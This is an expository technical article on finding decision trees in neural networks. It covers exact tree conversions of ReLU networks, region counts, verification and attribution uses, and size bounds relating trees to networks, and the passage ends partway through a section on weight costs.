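# Latent decision trees: reading a neural network as a hierarchy of splits

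## What it means to find a decision tree in a neural network

A decision tree sends an input through a sequence of tests, each depending on the answers so far, until the input reaches an end point that gives the output. A neural network turns an input into an output through layers of multiplication and addition, with a simple nonlinear step between them. Although the two are defined very differently, a trained network often seems to sort its inputs much as a tree would, with broad distinctions first (animal or plant) and finer ones inside them (bird or fish). Researchers have several methods for deriving such a tree from a network.

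"Latent decision tree" describes the tree that these methods are meant to find, but the term has no settled definition. "Latent" means hidden, as in "latent space", the space of a layer's internal values. Li, Song and colleagues (2022), who surveyed about three decades of work combining neural networks and decision trees, use the broader term "neural trees", which also covers networks that engineers build as trees from the start. People who report finding a tree in an ordinary network can mean quite different things by it.

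### A tree for four living things

*A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2018) uses a canary, a salmon, an oak and a rose to study how networks acquire categories. A decision tree that names these items could begin with the test "can it move?", separating the canary and the salmon from the oak and the rose. It would then use "can it fly?" only on the animals and "does it have petals?" only on the plants. Each test is a split, and each of the four end points is a leaf.

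Programs that learn trees from data usually pick the splits one at a time, from the top down, each time choosing the available test that leaves the labels least mixed. If the mix is measured by entropy, four items with four different names start at 2 bits. Splitting on movement leaves two pairs at 1 bit each, a gain of 1 bit. Splitting on flight leaves the canary alone and the other three together, which averages about 1.19 bits, a gain of only 0.81. The program therefore splits on movement, the broader distinction, first. This result depends on the measure, though. Gini impurity, another common measure, is the chance that a label drawn at random from a group is wrong for an item drawn at random from the same group. By this measure the two tests tie, because both splits lower the impurity from 0.75 to 0.5.

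Picking the best split at each step does not always give the best tree. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (Marton, 2026) illustrates this with data on survival after a heart attack. The best single first split uses a score for the motion of the heart wall. A tree that applies different thresholds to that score, depending on whether the patient has fluid around the heart, predicts survival much better, but picking splits one step at a time does not find it. Searching exhaustively for the best tree takes too much computation to be practical for anything but shallow trees.

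The tests come in several forms. An axis-aligned split compares one variable with a threshold, x ≥ t. An oblique split compares a weighted sum of several variables with a threshold, w·x ≥ t, so it can cut the input space at any angle. The tests in a soft tree return probabilities, usually σ(w·x + b), where σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. An input then goes partly down both branches, and its share in a leaf is the product of the probabilities along the path to that leaf.

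The more flexible tests are harder to read. *Feature Learning for Interpretable, Performant Decision Trees* (Good, Kovach and colleagues, 2023) points out that people may not find even an oblique split interpretable unless most of its weights are zero. In a soft tree, a prediction that averages over all the leaves involves every test in the tree. *Distilling a Neural Network Into a Soft Decision Tree* (Frosst and Hinton, 2017) avoids this by using only the most probable leaf, which makes predictions slightly less accurate.

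### The parts of a network

In the simplest networks, each layer takes the vector from the layer before, multiplies it by a weight matrix W, adds a bias vector b, and applies a fixed nonlinear function to each number in the result. A common choice is ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero, so a layer with input a computes ReLU(Wa + b). Training adjusts the weights and biases in small steps that reduce the error on examples. The number a unit outputs for a given input is its activation, and the vector of activations in a layer is that layer's representation of the input.

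A ReLU unit is somewhat like an oblique split, since it is on when a weighted sum exceeds a threshold and off otherwise. *Efficiently Transforming Neural Networks into Decision Trees* (2025) uses this similarity to rewrite a network as a tree with one path for each activation pattern, the list of which units are on and off. Unlike a yes-or-no split, however, a unit that is on also passes forward how far the sum exceeded the threshold.

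It is often hard to say what a single unit represents, because many units respond to several unrelated things, so researchers look for features instead. A feature here is a property of the input that the network represents, often as a direction in a representation. The further an input lies along the direction, the more strongly it has the property. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists four kinds of object called features, from individual neurons to the parts of a circuit (a subnetwork that explains some behaviour). Not every property is represented as a direction. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) collect counterexamples, including the days of the week, which some language models arrange in a circle. A threshold along one direction could separate the weekend from the working week on such a circle,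 but no single direction captures the order of the days.

Researchers usually find a direction with a linear probe, a linear model trained to predict a chosen property from a network's activations. The probe's accuracy can depend heavily on which property they choose. Lee and colleagues describe an experiment by Nanda and colleagues on a network trained on records of Othello games. Probes trained to distinguish black stones from white ones reached only 62 to 75% accuracy, while probes trained to distinguish "my stone" from "your stone" reached 99% at the fourth layer. The network did represent the board linearly, but in terms of whose stones they were rather than their color, which the researchers had tried first.

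Even a very accurate probe shows only that the information is present. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) stresses that later layers may never use this information, which can be left over from earlier processing. Evidence that the network uses it has to come from an intervention, which means deliberately changing the activations to see what happens to the output.

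### Three claims

"There is a decision tree in this network" can mean any of the following.

1. The function claim: the network's function equals some tree, so that the two give the same output for every input.
2. The representation claim: the network's representations form a taxonomic hierarchy, with classes inside broader classes, as canaries are birds and birds are animals.
3. The computation claim: the network computes by conditional tests, where a later test matters only on one branch of an earlier one.

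The claim that a tree computes the same function as the network is easy to satisfy on a small set of inputs, since a tree with enough leaves can reproduce any finite table of answers. The claim is more informative when the tree matches the network exactly on all possible inputs, or when the tree is short. Researchers often settle for an approximation and train a surrogate tree, a separate decision tree that imitates the network. They score it by fidelity, the share of inputs on which the two outputs match.

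Trees that group items differently can have the same fidelity. Suppose a network names all four items correctly. The tree that starts with "can it move?" has a fidelity of 100%. So does a tree that separates one item at a time by testing "can it fly?", then "can it swim?", then "does it have bark?". The second tree has no animal category, but fidelity doesn't distinguish it from the first. (A network that ran the second tree would satisfy the computation claim without the representation claim.) Frosst and Hinton acknowledge that their surrogate mimics the network's function but "works in a completely different way".

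The representation claim can also hold without the computation claim. Saxe and colleagues studied networks with no ReLU, only two weight matrices applied in sequence. Such a network learns to output an item's properties when given its identity. In a slightly enlarged version of their data, all four items grow, the two animals move, the two plants have roots, and each item has one property of its own: flying, swimming, bark or petals.

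A standard piece of matrix algebra, the singular value decomposition, breaks the finished network's mapping into four additive parts. One part is common to all the items. The others are an animal–plant axis, a bird–fish axis and a tree–flower axis, and every item has a position on each. The canary and the salmon sit together on the animal–plant axis and at opposite ends of the bird–fish axis, where the oak and the rose are both at zero. Distances in the hidden layer follow the taxonomy, with the canary closer to the salmon than to either plant. So the representation claim holds. Here is how the network arrives at its output for "can fly" (the tree–flower axis adds nothing to this property):

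| Item | Common part | Animal–plant | Bird–fish | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canary | ¼ | ¼ | ½ | 1 |
| Salmon | ¼ | ¼ | −½ | 0 |
| Oak | ¼ | −¼ | 0 | 0 |
| Rose | ¼ | −¼ | 0 | 0 |

The network gets every answer right without running any test. It puts all four items through the same two matrices and adds up the results. It computes a bird–fish position for the rose, as it does for the canary, but the rose's value is zero.

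On these four inputs, a contribution of zero is equivalent to a skipped question, but the two differ when we intervene on the representation. If we move the rose's representation some distance towards "bird", the output for "can fly" rises by exactly as much as it would for the canary. In a network that ran its tests in order, the same change would have no effect, because the rose would already be on the plant branch.

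ReLU lets a network use the bird–fish value on one branch only, as the computation claim requires. Let a be 1 for animals and 0 for plants, and let b run from −1 for a fish to 1 for a bird. A unit that computes ReLU(b + 10a − 10) outputs ReLU(b) for an animal. For a plant it computes ReLU(b − 10), which is zero for every b in that range. You can't tell from the positions of the four items on the three axes whether a later layer has such a unit.

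Li and colleagues make much the same distinction when they describe decision trees as class hierarchies implemented by decision branches. They put networks that use a class hierarchy without branches in a separate category, as only half integrated with trees.

### Major features first

People also say that a network splits its inputs "along major features", meaning that the splits nearest the root use the features that explain the most variation. In the four-item data, leaving aside what all the items share, the animal–plant axis accounts for three fifths of the variation in the properties, and the bird–fish and tree–flower axes for one fifth each. Saxe and colleagues found the same ordering in data they generated from a branching family tree, where broader distinctions were always stronger. Networks of this kind learn the stronger distinctions sooner.

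"Explain most" can mean accounting for a large share of the variation in the data or greatly reducing error on the task. If the only task were to say whether an item has petals, the best first split would be on petals, even though the largest difference among the items would still be between animals and plants. A tree built from variation and a tree built from error could therefore have different roots, even for the same network and data.

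It also matters whether the root split belongs to the tree or to the network. Frosst and Hinton trained a soft tree on positions from the board game Connect 4, and its first split separated games with pieces at the edges of the board from games with pieces in the centre. They concluded that Connect 4 games fall into two types that develop differently, which seems reasonable. It is a further claim that a neural network playing or judging Connect 4 makes the same distinction first.

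### Why people want the tree

A decision tree is useful mainly because a person can read a path through it and check it. Frosst and Hinton explain that a network's hidden layers are hard to read this way because they use distributed representations, in which many units together carry each piece of information. The effect of one active unit depends on all the others in its layer, so examining it alone reveals little. A tree's prediction rests on a fairly short list of decisions, and AIhub's *Making decision trees accurate again* (2020) adds that a reader can verify or challenge each decision separately. For example, the four-item tree would classify a penguin as "salmon", and a reader can see that the flight test caused the error and the movement test worked correctly.

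Real trees are often harder to follow. In benchmarks by Good and colleagues, a conventional tree needed about 6 splits on a small data set of iris flowers and about 320 on one of handwritten digits. A tree that tests a network's internal features has a further problem, because a reader can understand a path only to the extent that someone has been able to name the directions it tests.

How much of the tree has to exist in the network depends on what the tree is for. Frosst and Hinton discard the network after training and use the tree in its place, so the tree only has to imitate the network's function well. *Neural net / decision tree hybrids*, a post on the forum LessWrong, has the more ambitious aim of reorganising large models into trees of small parts, so that auditors could inspect, retrain or remove a single branch. This would work on a network as it stands only if the computation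 claim is true of it. The linear four-item network, for example, has no plant branch to remove, and deleting its animal–plant axis makes the answers for all four items wrong.

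## The exact decision tree inside a ReLU network

The function claim is true for every ReLU network. Given its weights, anyone can write down a finite tree of oblique splits that matches the network exactly, apart from rounding error.

### From activation patterns to paths

A ReLU unit that is on in effect multiplies its weighted sum by 1, and a unit that is off multiplies it by 0. So once we know which units are on, we can replace every ReLU in the network with a multiplication by 1 or 0. What remains is a chain of multiplications and additions, and such a chain collapses into a single linear function of the input. (Strictly speaking the function is affine, because it includes a constant term, but most of this literature calls it linear.)

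To write this out, let Wₖ and bₖ be the weights and biases of layer k. Let Sₖ be a diagonal matrix with a 1 for each unit of layer k that is on and a 0 for each unit that is off. The first layer's weighted sums are W₁x + b₁, and the second layer's are W₂S₁(W₁x + b₁) + b₂. If we keep multiplying out, the weighted sums in layer k always have the form Vₖx + cₖ, where

V₁ = W₁ and c₁ = b₁,

Vₖ = WₖSₖ₋₁Vₖ₋₁ and cₖ = WₖSₖ₋₁cₖ₋₁ + bₖ.

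Vₖ holds the effective weights of layer k, meaning the weights its units in effect apply to the raw input, given which earlier units are on.

The tree tests whether each hidden unit is on, one unit at a time, layer by layer. The test for unit j in layer k is an oblique split that checks whether row j of Vₖ times x, plus entry j of cₖ, is above zero. The split's weights depend on the matrices S₁ to Sₖ₋₁, which record the results of earlier tests on the path, so the same unit can produce a different split on each branch. After the last hidden unit, the whole pattern is known, and the leaf holds the linear function that the network computes for that pattern. With N hidden units, the complete tree has N levels of tests and 2ᴺ leaves.

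Each leaf here contains a formula, whereas the leaves of the four-item tree contained names. For a classifier, this difference is small, because a few extra splits at the bottom of the tree replace each formula with class labels. The network picks the class with the highest score, and comparing two linear scores is another oblique split.

The order of the tests within a layer is arbitrary, since units in the same layer don't depend on one another. Renumbering the units of the first layer gives the tree a different root without changing the network's function, so the root need not be related to a major feature.

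### A network with one input

Take a network with a single input x and three units: a = ReLU(x), b = ReLU(x − 1) and c = ReLU(a − 2b − 0.5), where c is also the output. The tree first tests whether a is on (x > 0) and then whether b is on (x > 1). The test for c depends on those two results.

If a is on and b is off, then a equals x and b equals 0. The weighted sum for c is then x − 0.5, so c is on when x is above 0.5. If both a and b are on, the sum is x − 2(x − 1) − 0.5 = 1.5 − x, so c is on when x is below 1.5. The same fixed weights therefore give c two tests, with different thresholds and opposite directions, depending on whether b is on.

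Three units have eight on–off patterns, but only five can occur:

| a | b | c | Inputs | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| off | off | off | x ≤ 0 | 0 |
| on | off | off | 0 < x ≤ 0.5 | 0 |
| on | off | on | 0.5 < x ≤ 1 | x − 0.5 |
| on | on | on | 1 < x < 1.5 | 1.5 − x |
| on | on | off | x ≥ 1.5 | 0 |

Any x above 1 is also above 0, so b is never on while a is off, which rules out two patterns. If a and b are both off, c's sum is −0.5 for every x, so c is off too, which rules out a third. We can delete the leaves for these three patterns without changing the function. In *Neural Networks are Decision Trees*, Aytekin (2022) did the same with a small network trained to compute y = x², cutting its tree from 16 leaves to 5.

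The first two rows of the table have the same output and sit next to each other, so a tree that splits x at 0.5, 1 and 1.5 computes the same function with four leaves instead of five, and without splitting on a. In *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns*, Hanin and Rolnick (2019) distinguish activation regions, where the activation pattern stays the same, from linear regions, where the linear function stays the same. The example has five activation regions and four linear regions. Hanin and Rolnick prove that a network never has more linear regions than activation regions, and that for typical weights the two numbers are close.

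### Many tests from few weights

A complete tree for M units has 2ᴹ − 1 tests, but the network has far fewer independent weights, so the tests must be related. Lee and Jaakkola (2019), in *Oblique Decision Trees from Derivatives of ReLU Networks*, showed how they are related in networks with one unit per layer, where each unit receives the raw input and the outputs of all earlier units. M such units represent an oblique tree of depth M with up to 2ᴹ leaves.

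They show that changing one earlier answer changes the weights of a later test only by a multiple of the weights in the earlier test. The three-unit example follows this rule. When b switches on, c's sum goes from x − 0.5 to 1.5 − x. The difference is −2(x − 1), which is b's own weighted sum multiplied by −2, the weight on the connection from b to c. So the network can produce a very large tree, but only one whose branches are variations on each other. Most trees of depth M are out of its reach. (The reverse conversion works for any tree, but Lee and Jaakkola's construction spends one unit on each test.)

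Lee and Jaakkola prove that what they call locally constant networks and oblique decision trees can represent exactly the same functions. The output of an ordinary ReLU network is linear within a region, so its gradient there is constant. A locally constant network computes its final output from these gradients, or from the activation pattern itself, so every leaf holds a constant, as in a conventional tree.

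The purpose was to train better trees, and it worked fairly well. The test used about 41,000 molecules labelled for activity against HIV. A model's score was how often it ranked an active molecule above an inactive one, so guessing would score 0.5. The network scored 0.728, while the best of three other methods for training a single tree scored 0.636. A random forest, which averages many trees, did better than both at 0.796. The shared weights seem to have helped, because the other single trees soon overfitted as they grew deeper, while the network kept improving.

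### Converting trained networks

Nguyen, Kasmarik and Abbass (2020), in *Towards Interpretable ANNs*, turned the construction into an algorithm called EC-DT ("exact-convertible decision tree"). It builds the tree unit by unit and writes each path as a rule, a list of inequalities followed by the output. It then deletes any rule whose inequalities cannot all be true. One of the four paths is contradictory in their small example, a network that computes XOR (true when exactly one of two inputs is true).

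They applied EC-DT to classifiers with two hidden layers of five units, which have 1,024 possible patterns, and also to networks that steer a simulated sheepdog. As a comparison, they trained ordinary axis-aligned trees to imitate the same networks, using a standard program called C5. EC-DT had a fidelity of 100% on every problem, as it should. The sizes of the trees are more interesting. Here are the averages for three of the problems, after pruning:

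| Problem | Method | Fidelity | Rules | Conditions per rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Room occupancy | C5 | 99.95% | 2.5 | 1.2 |
| Room occupancy | EC-DT | 100% | 13.5 | 11 |
| Particle collisions | C5 | 84.9% | 86 | 6.7 |
| Particle collisions | EC-DT | 100% | 110 | 11 |
| Collecting sheep | C5 | 94.2% | 791 | 5.0 |
| Collecting sheep | EC-DT | 100% | 232 | 9 |

On room occupancy, the exact tree is 0.05 percentage points more accurate than C5 but far harder to read. Its rules have eleven conditions, each involving a weighted sum of several variables, while most C5 rules have one or two conditions on single variables. On the sheepdog problem, however, the exact tree is more compact, with less than a third as many rules as C5, because C5's axis-aligned splits can follow a slanted boundary only in small steps.

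EC-DT quickly becomes impractical because each additional unit can double the size of the tree. *Efficiently Transforming Neural Networks into Decision Trees* (Monke, Fresz and colleagues, November 2025) introduced a faster algorithm called RENTT. RENTT runs a data set through the network and records which activation patterns occur, then builds the tree layer by layer, computing effective weights only for those patterns. Every leaf contains at least one data point, so a data set of 150 flowers produces at most 150 leaves, however many units the network has.

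On three small classification data sets, RENTT's running time grew roughly as the number of hidden units raised to a power between 1.3 and 1.5. For EC-DT, the fitted power was about 19. If these trends continued to 10,000 hidden units, a size at which nobody ran either algorithm, RENTT would take between 3 and 30 minutes and EC-DT about 10⁵⁷ seconds. By the same extrapolation, RENTT would need 31 to 630 gigabytes of memory, and the workstation in the experiments had 96. Monke and colleagues go on to compute explanations for much smaller networks, most with hidden layers of 8 and 4 units and the largest with layers of 64 and 32.

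RENTT is fast because it keeps only the activation patterns that occur in the data used to build the tree. The tree equals the network on that data, but it has no path for a new input whose pattern never occurred there. The user has to keep the original network and add the missing path when such an input appears. Removing only the impossible patterns, as EC-DT does, would keep the tree exact everywhere but would lose much of the speedup.

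The theory also covers convolutional and recurrent networks. A convolutional layer, which slides one small filter across an image, is equivalent to a large weight matrix with many zeros and repeated entries. Max pooling, which keeps the largest value in a patch, becomes a series of pairwise comparisons. A recurrent network, which processes a sequence step by step, adds a level to the tree for every unit at every time step. The RENTT software handles only fully connected networks so far, and its developers expect difficulty with image tasks, where both the networks and the trees are much larger.

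### How many leaves a network uses

The figure of 2ᴺ leaves is an upper limit. Hanin and Rolnick asked how many activation patterns a typical network has, and found far fewer. For N units and d inputs, with N at least as large as d, they prove that the average number of activation regions per unit volume of input space is at most

(TN)ᵈ / d!,

where T is a constant that depends on how steep the network's functions are and how spread out its biases are. The average is over random weights, as in a network before training. Depth doesn't appear in the formula, although the *maximum* possible number of regions grows exponentially with depth.

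The reason is easiest to see with one input. In the three-unit example, a and b each switch once as x increases, while c switches on at 0.5 and off again at 1.5. That makes four switching points and five regions. Three units in a single layer can make at most four regions, so the extra one comes from c switching twice. To get close to the maximum number of regions, a deep network needs many units that switch back and forth many times. According to Hanin and Rolnick, this takes either very steep functions or carefully coordinated weights. Random weights rarely produce either, and training doesn't seem to do so easily.

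They checked this on networks learning to recognise handwritten digits, counting the regions in flat two-dimensional slices through the input space. The count began at about N²/2. For a network with three layers of 20 units, that is around 1,800, compared with a limit of 2⁶⁰, or about 10¹⁸. During training the count dipped slightly and recovered, and never grew exponentially. It also stayed close to its starting value when the networks had to memorise random data, a task on which more regions should help.

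These small numbers apply only to the slices, however. A digit image has 784 pixels, and when a network has fewer units than inputs, the theorem's bound is again 2ᴺ. So the results show that a typical plane between images crosses relatively few of the network's leaves, but not that the complete tree of an image classifier is small.

Later estimates of the number of regions are also far below the theoretical limit. *The Geometry of ReLU Networks through the ReLU Transition Graph* (2025) estimates region counts for networks of various shapes, averaged over five random seeds. With layers 128 units wide, the estimate rises from about 4,400 regions at depth 2 to about 7,100 at depth 4, while the theoretical limit rises from 66 million to more than 10¹⁵. Plate, Ganzer and colleagues (2026), in *Optimization with Region-Reduced ReLU Neural Networks*, survey several tighter limits and note that trained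 networks usually have fewer regions than even these allow. They also cite Gamba and colleagues, who found that many regions in trained networks are redundant because neighbouring regions have nearly the same linear function. A tree that tolerates small errors could merge many of the leaves for these regions.

### Smooth activations

This works only if the activation function has a finite number of straight pieces. Leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative numbers by a small constant instead of setting them to zero, has two pieces, so it also works. If the function has three pieces, each test has three branches.

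The sigmoid and tanh functions are curved everywhere, so no finite set of linear pieces reproduces them exactly. As Aytekin notes, even a single such unit would need a tree of infinite width. Short straight segments can approximate the curve, but the tree grows very fast as segments are added. Ten units with two segments each have 1,024 patterns, and with eight segments each they have more than a billion. A smooth function at the end of the network doesn't complicate the tree, because one can apply it to the leaf's result.

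In practice, smooth units often work better than units that give an exact tree. Lee and Jaakkola's network learned poorly unless they began training with softplus, a rounded version of ReLU, and gradually sharpened it toward ReLU. When they kept softplus to the end, scores improved on all five of their data sets, but the network was only approximately a tree. Most large language models also use smooth units, and their attention layers multiply activations by one another, so this construction doesn't provide a finite exact tree for them.

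### Does an exact tree make a network interpretable?

In the first abstract, from 11 October 2022, Aytekin concluded from the equivalence that neural networks are "interpretable by design" and that the view of them as black boxes is obsolete. By the third version, two weeks later, Aytekin had removed this claim and presented the work more modestly, as a step towards dealing with the black-box problem. The stronger idea still appears in *Deriving Equivalent Symbol-Based Decision Models from Feedforward Neural Networks* (Seidel and Borghoff, 2025), which presents its own conversion into trees as a way to make a network's inner workings transparent.

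The problem with this inference is that the conversion works on any weights, whether or not the network has been trained. A network with random weights that has learned nothing also yields a tree with 100% fidelity. (This makes untrained networks a useful control for other kinds of tree too.) Plate and colleagues give the example of a randomly initialised network with two inputs and two hidden layers, in which they count 107 linear regions. By fixing units that almost never switch and merging units that behave alike, they reduce it to 44 regions while keeping nearly the same function (R² = 0.998). So an untrained network can have an exact tree, and a fairly compact approximation to it, without containing any logic for a reader to find.

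The number of leaves in the tree tells us little about what the network has learned. In Hanin and Rolnick's experiments, it was about the same before and after training, and for real digits and random data. If training puts readable logic into a network, that logic must be in the choice of splits.

The linear network from the four-item example has no ReLU units, so its exact tree has no splits, only a single leaf containing a linear function. The network still satisfies the representation claim, so the claim can hold even when the exact tree is uninformative.

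In the exact tree, later tests depend on earlier answers because each unit has been rewritten in terms of the raw input. The complete tree still tests every unit on every path, except where earlier answers have already settled the result, as with c when x is below 0. The network itself computes all three units for every x. Since any ReLU network can be rewritten this way, the dependence doesn't establish the much more specific computation claim that a network has, for example, a bird–fish test that matters only for animals.

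The complete tree is also hard to read. For the digit network with three layers of 20 units, every path has 60 tests, and every test has a weight for each of 784 pixels. A single path therefore has about 47,000 weights, while the whole network has fewer than 17,000. Monke and colleagues acknowledge that their trees are too complex to understand directly, and they use them to calculate something simpler.

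### Verification and attribution

An exact tree that people can't read is still useful for some purposes, as long as a computer can work through it. Exactness matters a great deal for those purposes.

One of these purposes is verification, such as checking whether changing a classifier's inputs by up to 1% could change its answer. Inside a single leaf, the conditions on the path are linear inequalities and the scores are linear functions, so standard linear programming can determine whether such a change exists there. Repeating this for every leaf that the altered inputs can reach either finds such a change or proves that there is none. Testing thousands of altered inputs might find one but can't rule one out. A surrogate tree with 99% fidelity could not provide the proof either, because the dangerous input might be in the 1% where the tree and the network disagree.

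Solvers can, in effect, search the exact tree without first writing it all out. As Plate and colleagues explain, a common method gives each ReLU unit a yes-or-no variable for whether it is on. The solver branches on these variables and abandons a branch as soon as it can show that the branch contains nothing useful, so it skips most of the tree. A unit that is always on or always off for the inputs in question needs no variable.

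The search is still slow because its running time typically grows exponentially with the number of variables, and even the best solvers can handle only fairly small networks with a few hidden layers. Plate and colleagues therefore reduce the number of regions before the search begins. When they used this method to design a production process for aviation fuel, with three networks modeling chemical reactions, computing time fell by 40 to 50% and the solutions were within 1% of the reference. The time saved is worth that small difference in process design, but the method would be riskier for a safety proof, since a proof about the reduced network doesn't automatically apply to the original.

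The other main use is attribution, which means working out how much each input contributed to an output. In a leaf with output v·x + c, input j has weight vⱼ and contributes vⱼxⱼ. The contributions and the constant c add up exactly to the output. RENTT includes a method that calculates these numbers. Monke and colleagues treat them as ground truth and compare them with popular methods that use only the network's inputs and outputs, such as LIME and SHAP. LIME fits a simple model to the network's outputs around the input in question. SHAP starts from the network's average prediction and averages the effect of revealing each input.

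For a network trained to compute |x|, the leaf weights were correctly −1 for negative x and 1 for positive x. SHAP's results matched after correction for its different starting point, while LIME produced a series of plateaus. On real data, the typical difference between RENTT's contributions and those of the other methods was 1.5 to 5.5 times the average size of the contributions in regression tasks, and 17 to 104 times in classification tasks.

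These figures are not simply errors by LIME and SHAP, partly because the methods measure somewhat different things. RENTT measures contributions from zero, while SHAP measures them from the average prediction, and this accounted for most of the gap on the test functions with known answers. RENTT also calculates contributions before the final sigmoid or softmax converts the scores into probabilities. If the other methods explained the probabilities, as they commonly do, some of the difference in classification is one of scale.

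An exact attribution can apply to only a narrow range of inputs. In the three-unit network, the output at x = 0.9 is 0.4, the sum of a contribution of 0.9 from x and a constant of −0.5. At x = 1.1 the output is also 0.4, but x contributes −1.1 and the constant is 1.5. Both attributions are exact for their own leaf, but someone who saw only one would get a poor idea of how the output depends on x, and might reasonably prefer a method that averages over a wider area.

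RENTT's trees also record how many data points reach each leaf, so a developer can see where the network has very little data. In some experiments, the trees showed that a network with many ReLU units computed a single linear function on its data, so a much simpler model would have worked as well.

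## When a tree is a short description of a network

The exact tree of a ReLU network can have far more leaves than the network has weights. A different tree might compute the same function with so few leaves that a person could read all of it. Whether such a tree exists depends on the function and on what the splits are allowed to test.

### From a tree to a network

Any function with a small tree also has a small network. *Neural Random Forests* (Biau, Scornet and Welbl, 2016) describes how to turn a tree with K leaves into a network with two hidden layers. Sethi published a construction of this kind in 1990, and Brent (1991) called the idea "by no means new".

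The first hidden layer has K − 1 units, one for each test, which output 1 for "yes" and −1 for "no". The next layer has K units, one for each leaf. A leaf unit takes input only from the tests on the path to its leaf, with a weight of 1 where the path follows "yes" and −1 where it follows "no". If the path has ℓ tests, the weighted sum is ℓ for an input that follows the whole path and at most ℓ − 2 for any other input. Adding an offset of ½ − ℓ makes the total positive only for inputs that belong in the leaf, so only the correct leaf unit turns on. The output layer then returns that leaf's value.

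The four-item tree becomes three test units (move, fly, petals) and four leaf units. For the canary, the test units output 1, 1 and −1. The canary's leaf unit gets 1 + 1 − 1.5 = 0.5 and turns on. The salmon's and oak's get −1.5, and the rose's gets −3.5.

This network runs all three tests at once, including whether the canary has petals. But if we change the petals result to "yes", both plant units stay off and the output is still "canary". The petals test matters only for plants, so the computation claim is true of this network even though it doesn't run the tests in sequence. The tree is also visible in the wiring, because the root is the only test that connects to every leaf unit. Further training can blur this structure. Biau and colleagues replace the thresholds with smooth functions and train the network from there, after which an input can belong partly to several leaves.

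The network has 2K − 1 hidden units, however deep the tree is. *Comparison of the Representational Power of Random Forests, Binary Decision Diagrams, and Neural Networks* (Kumano and Akutsu, 2022) shows that a network of ReLU units also need only grow in proportion to the size of the tree. A ReLU network can't jump from 0 to 1, but two ReLU units can make a steep ramp. When the inputs are all yes or no, none falls on the slope, so the ramp works as well as a jump.

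Translating a network into a tree can greatly increase its size. In *On Translations between ML Models for XAI Purposes*, De Colnet and Marquis (2023) worked out which types of classifier can be translated into which others with at most polynomial growth in size. Trees can be translated into networks within this limit, but some small networks have no compact equivalent tree.

### The majority vote

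Suppose n people vote yes or no, with n odd, and the output is the majority vote. A single threshold unit can compute this by counting the yes votes and checking whether there are at least m = (n + 1)/2. The smallest axis-aligned tree, which tests one vote at each split, has 2·C(n, m) leaves, where C(n, m) is the number of ways to choose m voters out of n. That is 6 leaves for 3 voters, 705,432 for 21, and about 4 × 10²⁹ for 101.

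To see why, take an input with exactly m yes votes, so that "yes" wins by one. The tree has to test all m yes votes. If it skipped one, we could change that vote and reverse the result, yet the input would still reach the same leaf. Now take a different set of m yes voters. At least one voter from the first set now votes "no", but the path to the first leaf requires a "yes" from that voter, so this input must reach a different leaf. There are C(n, m) such sets, and each needs its own leaf. Narrow wins for "no" likewise need another C(n, m) leaves. A tree that reads the votes in order and stops as soon as one side has m has exactly this many leaves, so no smaller tree exists.

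With 21 voters, each path has only 11 to 21 tests, so any one result is easy to check. But the tree as a whole is a poor description of the threshold unit. It also puts the first voter at the root, although all votes count equally. Starting with another voter gives a tree of the same size.

Most of the tree consists of repeated tests. After ten votes, only the number of yes votes so far matters, but the tree has a separate copy of the remaining tests for every order in which those votes could have come. In a decision diagram, branches can merge, so 121 tests are enough for 21 voters (one for each combination of 0 to 10 yes votes and 0 to 10 no votes so far). Kumano and Akutsu give the example of parity (whether the number of ones among d bits is odd). A tree for parity needs about 2ᵈ nodes, while the number of nodes in a diagram grows only in proportion to d.

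A random forest is another compact description. Akutsu, Melkman and Takasu (2023) point out in *On the Trade-off between the Number of Nodes and the Number of Trees* that n trees that each report one vote compute the majority if the forest outputs the answer most of its trees give. With fewer trees, each tree has to test more votes. Kumano and Akutsu prove that a forest of T trees needs at least on the order of (2ⁿ/√n)^(2/(T+1)) nodes to compute the majority. For three trees, this bound is roughly the square root of the bound for one.

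Allowing errors doesn't help much if every combination of votes is equally likely. A tree that computes the majority of the first three voters needs 6 leaves and matches the majority of all 21 on 63% of inputs, while one that uses the first eleven needs 924 leaves and matches on 77%. Real inputs are often correlated, though, and if most of the voters nearly always agreed, one or two tests would be enough.

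Trees are short when early answers make most of the other inputs irrelevant. Suppose four bits give the address of one of sixteen other bits, and the output is the value of that bit. A tree with 32 leaves can compute this function by testing the four address bits and then the bit they select. The function depends on all 20 of its inputs, much as the majority vote depends on all 21, but each path through the tree tests only five of them. The construction from Biau and colleagues turns the tree into a network with 63 hidden units, so the function has both a small tree and a small network.

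### What the splits may test

If a tree may use oblique splits, it can compute the majority vote with a single split, x₁ + … + xₙ ≥ m. The smallest tree for this function therefore has either 705,432 leaves or 2, depending on which tests we allow.

Oblique splits don't always help this much. *Lower bounds for linear decision lists* (Chattopadhyay, Mahajan and colleagues, 2019) compares two ways to decide whether two strings of n bits differ in more than half of their places. One is a network with two threshold units per place, one for each way the two bits can differ, and an output unit that counts how many are on. The other is a linear decision list, a tree of oblique splits in which each test either gives the answer or passes the input to the next test. Any such list needs at least about 2^(0.18n) tests. For strings of 100 bits, that is more than 260,000 tests, while the network has 201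 units.

The proof relies on the fact that a short list must give the same answer throughout some large block of inputs. A block pairs every string in one set with every string in another. This function is not constant on any large block, because every large block contains both a pair of strings that differs in few places and a pair that differs in many. The result covers only lists, so a tree that keeps branching on both sides might be smaller.

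If the tree can instead test whether the two strings differ at a given position, a single oblique split on the number of differences is enough. The network's hidden layer computes essentially these features. A tree over hidden units can therefore be tiny even when a list of tests on the raw input must be enormous.

A tree with one split on the network's final output reproduces any yes-or-no classifier perfectly, but it explains nothing because the network does all the computation before the split. The number of leaves in a tree therefore means little unless we also know how hard its splits are to compute.

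### The weight cost of a sharp edge

When the inputs are continuous, even a small tree can be hard for a network to match. The tree's output jumps at each threshold, but a ReLU network can only approximate a jump with a steep slope, which requires large weights. Kumar (2026), in *A Gap Between Decision Trees and Neural Networks*, studies this difficulty for ReLU networks with one hidden layer of unlimited width.

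Kumar measures it by Radon total variation. Many networks are trained with weight decay, which adds a penalty proportional to the sum of the squared weights. *Representation Costs in Data Science* (2026) defines a function's Radon total variation as the smallest weight-decay penalty with which a one-hidden-layer ReLU network can represent that function.

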